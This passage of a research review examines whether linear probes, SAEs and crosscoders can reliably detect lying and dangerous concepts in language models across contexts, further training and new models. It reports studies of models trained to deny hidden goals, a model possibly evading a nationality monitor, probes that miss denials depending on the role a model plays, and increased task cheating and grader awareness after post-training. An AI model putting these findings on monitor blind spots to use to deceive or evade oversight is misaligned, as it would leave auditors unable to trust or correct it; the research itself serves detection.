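*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored near chance on most of the datasets at the 1% threshold.

In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually scored honest answers higher than lies. Reversing the probe would help, but nobody would know to do this without labelled examples of this kind of lie. A similar probe at a deeper layer usually scored the lies higher than honest answers, but none of the lies reached the alarm threshold.

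Al Zami and colleagues point out that "I do not know the answer" can be a lie or the truth. Almost all the lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a response denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.92, without looking inside the model. To test for something beyond the wording, they put the same denial after questions a model can answer and questions nobody can. The direction from this contrast separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in a fourth.

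Training probes on more varied data may help them work across contexts. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most of these transcripts, the text itself shows whether the model's statement is false. They then tested the probes on AI agents that secretly carried out a second task during a user's job. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

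The probes also did well on most models in a set trained to deny a hidden goal, including some on which Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly. However, comparing the model's probabilities for admitting and denying a lie worked about as well (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the best probes). The more elaborate probes combine many layers and tokens, so their success shows that activations contain information about lying, but not that a single direction for lying keeps its meaning across contexts.

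Models may not have a single direction that represents truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that some truth directions work across many domains and others are specific to one. This would explain why probes transfer well in some studies and poorly in others. It also means that a new type of deception could evade a broadly trained detector. Training a separate probe for each type only partly solves the problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe made for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

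### Deciding what counts as deception

Some of these failures may come from faulty labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Strategic deception is hard to tell from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour certain nationalities when evaluating loan applications, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or only acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes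 about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

Role-play is also hard to label. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like the benchmark's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience, so a detector of deceptive intent perhaps shouldn't flag replies like these.

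A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was a different model called Qwen, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even under questioning. The effect was much weaker when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen". A benchmark that labelled Gemini's claim in the first case as a lie might therefore penalise a probe for correctly classifying it as sincere.

Using a model's written reasoning to label its lies avoids some of this ambiguity, but it counts any deception the reasoning doesn't mention as honest. Cooney and colleagues describe a more general circularity. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show what it really believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Tests of lie detectors can therefore include only lies that some other method can already expose, and may make the detectors look more reliable than they would be on other lies.

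### Misuse probes in production

Detecting misuse is easier because the label describes the request, which people can read, rather than the model's beliefs. Google already runs probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic has developed Constitutional Classifiers++, a production-grade system against jailbreaks. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe it as combining activations from several layers and scoring text as it streams.

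Long inputs are a known difficulty for such probes, and Kramár and colleagues at Google designed theirs partly to handle them. Averaging the probe's score over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens score 1 and the other 9,980 score 0, the average is 0.002. Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.01% for a text of 100 tokens and 1% for a text of 10,000. With either method, a threshold chosen on short requests may be wrong for long ones.

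The probe's training data can cause other failures. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that, besides question marks, their examples of harmful and harmless requests contained accidental clues in their formatting, such as how often they ended with a bracket. The team removed these formatting differences because a probe that had learned to look for brackets would have scored well in the laboratory and failed on real traffic. With the cleaned data, their linear probe remained almost perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

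A team monitoring for misuse can keep collecting and labelling new requests, so it has a good chance of noticing when a probe stops working. A team monitoring for deception is less likely to notice, because it has no comparable supply of confirmed lies.

### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 keeps the same representation of a fact throughout a conversation. They wrote yes-or-no questions, paired each with both answers, and saved the model's activations as it read the "yes" or "no". They then used logistic regression to fit a linear probe, which finds a direction in the activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions, so a direction that only represented "yes" would score no better than chance.

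Their margin score measures how well this works. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

[φ(q₁, correct) − φ(q₁, incorrect)] + [φ(q₂, correct) − φ(q₂, incorrect)] + …

If the probe gives "no" a score of 3 and "yes" a score of −2 for the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 for "no" and 2 for "yes", the question adds −3. A negative total means that, overall, the probe scores the incorrect answers higher.

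In the first test, the user declared an "opposite day", asked for the opposite of every real answer, and went through two examples. By the end, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in a second model, Qwen3 14B. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that these directions represented the answer the model was supposed to give. That is usually the factual answer, because post-training encourages it, but not on opposite day.

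They therefore fitted a new factuality direction on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, with labels always based on the facts. A direction that only tracked the expected answer would fail on this training data, because Gemma gave the wrong answer to 88% of the general questions on opposite day.

They then had Gemma read two conversations it had not written. One was a published discussion of whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct before and after it read the conversations.

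| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

The new direction's margin also stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. A monitor that checked the probe only on general knowledge during either conversation would have found nothing wrong. The chakra result is the more convincing of the two because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

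The direction reversed similarly whether or not Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation. Stories placed in Gemma's context had a much weaker effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model also called Gemma changed it somewhat more. The reversals were a little weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so larger models may be more prone to them.

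Context can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a second direction, at the token before the answer. Steering along it pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but after the chakra conversation it pushed answers about chakras towards "no". The effect didn't reverse in the consciousness conversation, so testing a steering vector in one long conversation doesn't show that it will work in another.

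The study covers only a few conversations. It also reads the factuality direction after the answer has appeared, so it can't show that the model used that direction to choose the answer.

An earlier paper by Schouten and colleagues, *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that truth directions are sensitive to context. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* reports that context also shifts the representations of many other concepts, and that the size of the shift depends partly on how concrete the concept is. A truth direction needs some of this sensitivity to be useful for monitoring an agent, because whether "the test passed" is true depends on what happened earlier in the session.

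### Three readings of the reversal

The chakra conversation may have changed what Gemma believes. Alternatively, the direction may represent what Gemma would say in its current role, while Gemma still has the correct information. Or the probe may only ever have measured something that usually correlates with truth.

If the model's belief had changed, the new belief should persist when the model switches roles without new evidence. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction moved back and forth as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues also added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin then moved much of the way back. They think role-play explains their findings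 better than a change of belief.

A real belief should also affect what a model does outside its role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical characters such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible "aether". Llama 3.3 70B spoke convincingly in character when prompted, but a truth probe still scored the character's false beliefs close to other false statements. Even after light training on in-character answers, the model defended these beliefs only 14% of the time when told that many experts disagreed. It used them in later reasoning about a third of the time.

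This seems to conflict with the reversal in Gemma, but the experiments differ in several ways. Sturgeon and colleagues applied their main probe to statements in the user's messages, while Lampinen and colleagues probed answers attributed to the model. A short prompt to play Darwin may also have less effect than a long conversation in which the model has apparently made the claims itself.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that many probes don't measure truth. The researchers had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it. Most probes could separate true answers given as an assistant from false answers given in character.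 But the two kinds of answer followed different prompts, so a probe could separate them by prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same role-play prompt.

In another test, the prompt was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe had to choose between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

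| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" after each answer | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first three probes come from earlier work. In the brackets test they nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe themselves, and its training data includes questions with an order to give the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflict. This makes its perfect score in the brackets test unsurprising, but its success with the role-play prompts is more informative. The probe also stayed above 0.9 on Gemma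 3 27B, the model whose factuality direction had reversed.

In short role-plays, then, a linear probe can still read what the ordinary assistant would say is true. This doesn't settle what happened in the chakra conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their direction on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and that direction still reversed. A useful next experiment would run von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the same conversation. If it kept scoring the correct answers higher, the original probe was probably the problem. If it reversed too, researchers could change Gemma's role without adding evidence, then give it a task that depends on the disputed claim.

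| Reading | Result after the role changes | What it means when a monitor raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The belief changed | The direction stays reversed, and the model acts on the claim | The model may be sincere but wrong |
| The direction follows the role | The direction returns to normal | The claim suits the role, and the model may know it is false |
| The probe never measured truth | Depends on what the probe does measure | Very little |

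If a model's beliefs can change, a lie detector needs to be paired with a fact-checker. If the probe is wrong, researchers can look for the cause of the error and train a better probe. I expect more than one of these explanations to apply across different probes and conversations, but the evidence is weakest for a lasting change of belief.

An auditor would have most reason to worry if a model's internal representations depended on the role it was playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. For non-paying users, training kept it close to the original model. When the prompt indicated a business customer, a probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt indicated a non-paying user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues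 suggest that the role the model plays for non-paying users may "believe" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who used this probe and tested the model only in that role would pass it.

Asking the model about a claim in a fresh conversation would remove the influence of the current role. This could work for general facts, such as facts about chakras, but not for a claim about what an agent has just done, because the new conversation would lack the events that make the claim true or false.

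## Whether representations survive further training

Gemma's factuality direction reversed during a conversation without any change to the model's weights. Further training does change the weights, so an auditor needs to know how much of what they learned about a base model, the product of pre-training, still holds for the assistant made from it and for later updates.

### Three kinds of drift

Representation drift can mean three different things, and each costs an auditor something different:

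1. The direction moves. The model still represents the concept, but along a new direction. The auditor has to refit the probe, and can reuse the old labelled examples.
2. The causal role changes. A probe can still read the concept, but the concept now affects behaviour differently. The auditor has to relabel it, which means repeating the steering experiments.
3. The information disappears. Even a new probe cannot read the concept, so the auditor has to start again with other evidence.

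Further training can weaken a probe by turning the direction that represents a concept. Suppose that texts with the concept score 3 units higher on the probe, on average, than texts without it, where one unit is the standard deviation within each group. If each group varies equally in every direction and training turns the concept's direction by an angle θ, the gap along the old direction shrinks to 3 × cos θ. The last column of the table uses a threshold that flags 1% of the texts without the concept.

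| Turn | Gap along the old direction | AUROC of the old probe | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

The old probe keeps half its signal after the direction turns 60 degrees and none after 90. A new probe fitted to the turned direction performs as in the top row at any angle. AUROC can also understate the effect of moderate drift. A 30-degree turn barely lowers AUROC but raises the share of cases the probe misses from 25% to 39%.

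*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that refitting a linear probe fully corrects for a pure rotation, because every linear probe on the old coordinates has a counterpart on the rotated ones that gives the same output for every input. This guarantee does not extend to monitoring single coordinates, as auditors do with SAE latents. If a concept sets one coordinate to 1 and the others to 0, a 45-degree rotation can change this to 0.71 on each of two coordinates.

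A failed probe isn't enough to tell which kind of drift occurred, or whether training caused the failure. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) applied old probes to a model adapted with learned vectors instead of new weights. The probes' scores fell from about 0.8, where 1 is perfect, to between 0.16 and 0.73, but padding the prompt to the same length lowered them by a similar amount. An auditor should therefore refit the probe first. If the new probe works, the information is still there, and the auditor can use steering to test whether its role has changed. If the new probe also fails, the information may be gone, or it may have taken a form that a linear probe can't read.

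### During pre-training

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through the pre-training of two small Pythia models. They trained separate SAEs at seven points, from the random initial weights to the finished model, and matched latents between consecutive points by how similarly they responded to the same 20,000 tokens. The rate at which new latents appeared fell about fortyfold during the first 1% of training and another tenfold over the rest.

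In each model, about 50 latents lasted through most of training. The inputs they responded to were largely settled after the first 1% of training, but their directions were still close to random and took much of the remaining training to settle. When the researchers put the early directions back into the finished dictionaries, the loss in the smaller model rose by 0.96, slightly more than the 0.90 from removing the latents altogether. A direction found that early would have been useless later, even with a correct label.

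This evidence comes from latents active on a lot of text, and many of those that mattered most mark things like boundaries between bytes. Narrow latents were far less durable. In the smaller model, only 0.6% of the latents with the least widely spread activity at the 1% mark survived to the end, compared with 43% of those with the most. Some of the apparent losses may be artefacts, since even SAEs trained separately on the same model differ. Still, a rare, dangerous concept would probably look more like the narrow latents.

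Behavioural tests can also miss later changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found features in a larger Pythia model that changed from detecting particular word fragments to detecting whole grammatical groups, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. A dictionary fitted to a finished model may not describe earlier versions of it. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a dictionary fitted to the weights that turn a finished model's last activation into word scores failed on early versions of those weights.

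### From base model to assistant

Probes often survive post-training better than the change in their directions would suggest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation. Distillation here meant fine-tuning the base model on text written by a stronger model.

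Further training turned the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the gap between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82–86% expected from the angles. Part of the turn may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' output. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for whether a prompt is unusually long, turned by similar amounts, so there was no sign that training had affected harmfulness in particular.

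The alarm threshold transferred less well. On harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes' false alarm rate was 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it did not reflect this change. An auditor who keeps an old probe should at least recheck its threshold. The type of training matters too. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone had hardly changed the activations of the available models, so the run could not test whether a probe survives a large change.

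Results for SAEs are more mixed. As Tsatsos recounts, Kissane and colleagues (2024) took an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B and inserted its reconstructions into the chat version. This preserved 98.85% of the model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version itself. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on base models reconstructed chat activations 7–8% worse across three model families, and that the latents stayed relevant but activated in different patterns. People write labels from those patterns, so an old label may no longer fit a latent that still helps with reconstruction.

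Some researchers keep one SAE fixed to measure what training changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this for training on examples, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does it for reinforcement learning. Because the SAE is fixed, any change in its readings must come from the model. But a latent's activity may fall because the concept is present less often or because the model now represents it in a different direction, and the reading alone doesn't show which. A fixed SAE also has no latent for a concept that training has added. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of latents. If that is typical, an auditor could focus on rechecking those.

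### Represented but used differently

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found evidence of all three kinds of drift. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In another, they judged negated statements about which country a city is in.

In the first task, how far the direction moved depended on where the probe read the activations. On the tokens of the text, moving a probe between versions worsened its performance by at most 0.15 on average, in the same units as the gap in the rotation example. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop in the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9. Some information also disappeared at this position, since even new probes did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one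 set of texts. The loss was partial and limited to this position, so a monitor could still have read the information from the tokens of the text.

The representation's role changed most clearly for negated statements. In the base version of Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's own answers tended to favour the false ones. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers separated them perfectly too. An auditor who checked only whether a probe could separate the statements would have found no change, even though the model had begun to use this information correctly.

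Training changed the representation of the statement itself, to a degree that varied between models, so later layers learning to read it properly can't fully explain the results. Laubrock copied activations from post-trained models into their base versions. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations for the statement, at one middle layer, produced 82% of the improvement in the answers. In three other models, the most this produced ranged from 19% to 45%.

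A small amount of training can change how a model uses a concept. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing. The model's answers on unseen news texts were almost perfect with the examples and slightly worse than chance without them, but the probes on the text itself hardly differed between the two versions. On students' chat messages, the examples moved the answers from chance to below chance. Even after a minor update, then, an auditor needs to test how the model uses a concept as well as whether a probe can read it.

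### One dictionary for two models

To find concepts that post-training may have added, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is an SAE trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single activity for a given text but a separate direction in each model:

x̂(base) = b(base) + f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

x̂(chat) = b(chat) + f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + …

A single latent can represent a concept even if the concept's direction differs between the two models. If the latent's two directions are about equally long, both models seem to represent the concept. If the base model's direction has shrunk to zero, the latent looks "chat-only", as if post-training had created it.

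*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many chat-only latents are artefacts of the sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the combined length of its two directions, which causes two errors.

The first, complete shrinkage, removes weak contributions. If a latent, considered on its own, has a true contribution of length a to an activation, the crosscoder learns the contribution c that minimises (a − c)² + λc, which is c = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept that contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets 0.8 and 0, so it looks chat-only even though the base model has it too.

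The second, latent decoupling, splits a shared concept into two latents. If both directions have length 1 and the activity is f, the penalty for a shared latent is 2f. The penalty is also 2f for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on the same texts, since each adds f. The pair reconstructs both models as well as the shared latent does, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent.

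Minder and colleagues tested whether supposedly chat-only latents were specific to the chat model by measuring how well each one explained activations in the base model. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were not. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text and does not penalise the lengths of the directions. Most of its chat-only latents were specific to the chat model, including latents for several kinds of refusal and one for false statements by the user. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

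The genuine latents also affected behaviour. The researchers added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of a reply, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole replies, however, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

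Crosscoders also can't show whether post-training created a concept or only changed when an existing one is active. Because they are trained to reconstruct activations, they may miss a change in how later layers use a concept if its direction and activity stay the same.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A simpler method is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for 33 model organisms, each trained on a narrow topic such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The researchers averaged the differences over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then used the averages for steering and translated them into words.

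One model acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The difference between its activations before and after this training translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and steering the model with that difference put cats into a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

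The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model are probably a form of overfitting, so they are less encouraging for auditors than they seem. Removing them made the models worse on their training topic and better on unrelated text, and mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated them. Broad post-training may leave much weaker traces, so an audit that catches most narrowly trained model organisms could catch a smaller share of the flaws that arise in ordinary training.

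### Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

The evidence discussed so far comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview compares the base and final versions of a frontier model. When both versions read the same text, directions for emotions were mostly about equally active, but directions for traits such as careful, rigorous thinking were more active in the final version.

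The effects of individual features were less stable. Anthropic had the two versions continue transcripts from just before a misaligned action, and found that cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased most during post-training. It was difficult to trace such changes to particular features because the features' causal effects, measured by steering, often changed over post-training. Higher activity in a feature that once encouraged an action could now make that action less likely. Anthropic also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect and how much its activity had shifted. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained more, because it turned up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

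The finding has more than one possible cause. Anthropic trained its SAE on a version of the model from partway through post-training, so the SAE's directions may fit the base model less well. If a concept's direction had turned by 60 degrees, steering along the SAE's direction would push the concept only half as hard, even if the concept's role had stayed the same. A turn of less than 90 degrees can weaken an effect this way but can't by itself reverse it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by refitting each direction in both versions and then comparing the effects of steering.

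Either way, the result is a problem for the absence argument. The probe studies give some support to Goldowsky-Dill's idea of learning features of high concern before safety training, since they suggest these features would remain readable afterwards. But the developer would still have to repeat the causal tests on the final model, where examples of the dangerous behaviour should be hardest to find.

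Training can also change how often a concept is active, even if the concept's direction and role stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that "grader awareness", a model's awareness that something is scoring its work, increased during training. A monitor calibrated on an early version of a model could therefore raise too many or too few alarms on a later one.

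Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's readings uninformative. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tries to reduce this risk. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems it found by monitoring Mythos Preview's features, but "never used feature activations as a direct training signal". Those fixes still gave the monitor some indirect influence on what the model learned, though presumably much less than training directly on the activations would have.

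## Whether larger and different models share the same concepts

A developer's next model is usually a new network, and its activation space has no fixed relation to the old one's. A "deception" direction from the old model has no established meaning in the new one, and may not even have the right number of entries. An auditor could still reuse much of the earlier work if the two models had the same concepts in a similar arrangement, because they could map one space onto the other and apply the old labels to the new model.

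### Reasons to expect convergence

John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting a model's search, also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the idea that people mostly need to know only the facts about a system that affect things far away from it. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. Wentworth holds that such short summaries usually exist, that most human concepts are summaries like these, and that many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same ones.

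Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* formalizes part of this question for two agents that predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. If both agents' variables are "natural", each can roughly be translated into the other. A variable is natural if it accounts for everything the parts of the data have in common, and if an agent can still work it out when part of the data is missing. The bias of a bent coin is an example. Once an agent knows the bias, one batch of 1,000 flips doesn't help it predict the next, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias.

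The theorem doesn't establish that a language model's features meet these conditions. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, criticises its progress and its relevance to alignment. The hypothesis is also about concepts for describing the world, so models that share a concept of deception could still represent their own plans to deceive in different ways.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that neural networks trained for different purposes, on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

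They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world in which pictures and words are both complete records of the same events. Some training methods produce vectors whose dot products reflect how often two observations a and b occur close together:

x(a) · x(b) ≈ log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

If events a and b each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.5% of the time, they coincide 50 times as often as chance would predict, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. Because the records in pictures and in words are both complete, these probabilities are the same in each. A model trained on either would learn the same dot products, up to a constant. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so an auditor could easily translate between such models.

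Huh and colleagues accept that images and text don't contain all the same information. A picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, so they expect image and text models to converge only on the information that both kinds of data contain. They add that specialised systems might not converge at all, and that researchers' preference for human-like AI may explain some of the similarity between models.

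### Truth directions in larger models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, provide evidence that one safety-relevant concept, truth, becomes more general as models grow. They gave statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and matching statements using "smaller", to LLaMA-2 models of three sizes and looked at the main directions in which the activations varied.

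| Model size | Arrangement of the statements |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Grouped by surface details, such as whether "eighty" appears |
| 13 billion | True and false separate, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" |
| 70 billion | True and false separate in the same direction for both |

A probe trained only on "larger" statements could therefore get "smaller" statements backwards in the middle model. Training on both kinds largely solved this. In the two bigger models, probes trained only on these two kinds of number comparison judged the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

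Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they could not separate truth from common belief, and they tested only one family of models. A truth direction can also become less dependable as models get larger. For example, Gemma's factuality direction reversed more strongly in larger versions.

### Measuring the similarity of two models

Two models' activations can have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers compare how each model arranges the same set of inputs. Three measures are common:

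- **Mutual nearest neighbours** finds the inputs closest to each input in both models, and gives the share that the two lists have in common.
- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, and calculates how well the two lists agree, often by rank.
- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the two models' tables of dot products. The directions in which activations vary most dominate the result.

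Huh and colleagues applied the first measure to captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the captions to language models and the pictures to vision models. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours matched. With 1,024 pictures, about 0.1 neighbours would match by chance on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

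Two models can get a nearly perfect similarity score even when one lacks a concept the other has. Suppose model A has 101 unrelated concepts that vary equally across the inputs, and model B has 100 of them in the same arrangement. Their CKA is √(100/101), or 0.995. If the missing concept were rare, its variance would be far smaller and the score would be indistinguishable from 1. The nearest-neighbour score can also miss a rare concept, because one that appears in one text in a million has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,024. An auditor who wants to know whether two models share a rare concept has to test for it directly.

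### What remains of the Platonic result

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate scores of representational similarity, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). Unrelated activations get a higher CKA when they have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs. Deeper models have more, which raises the best score expected by chance.

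To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but not on how far apart inputs are.

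In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they connected all the inputs using the set of links with the shortest total length. More capable models agreed more on which inputs these links joined, even after the same correction. When the links also had to be similar in length across models, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. If the same holds between two language models, an auditor would have to recalibrate any tool carried from one to the other, because alarm thresholds and steering vector strengths depend on distances.

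A sample of 1,024 pictures is also too small to test fine detail. An input's "nearest" neighbour may be very different from it because the sample contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched among 15 million pictures, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among so many pictures, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. At a million pictures, better language models already no longer tended to agree more with vision models.

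Pairs of language models or of vision models agreed much better, still scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a separate test on captions, six language models ordered the examples within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging for auditors, who mostly need to move between language models. However, the captions described ordinary objects and animals, so the result provides little evidence about whether models share concepts such as an intention to deceive.

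Similar training data might explain much of this agreement. If language models are alike because they all learned from human writing, a model that learned mostly by reinforcement learning could be less like them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among models that predict how an environment changes, but with limits that depend on their architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the "statistical model of reality" Huh and colleagues describe isn't something a representation could converge to.

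### Matching neurons and dictionaries

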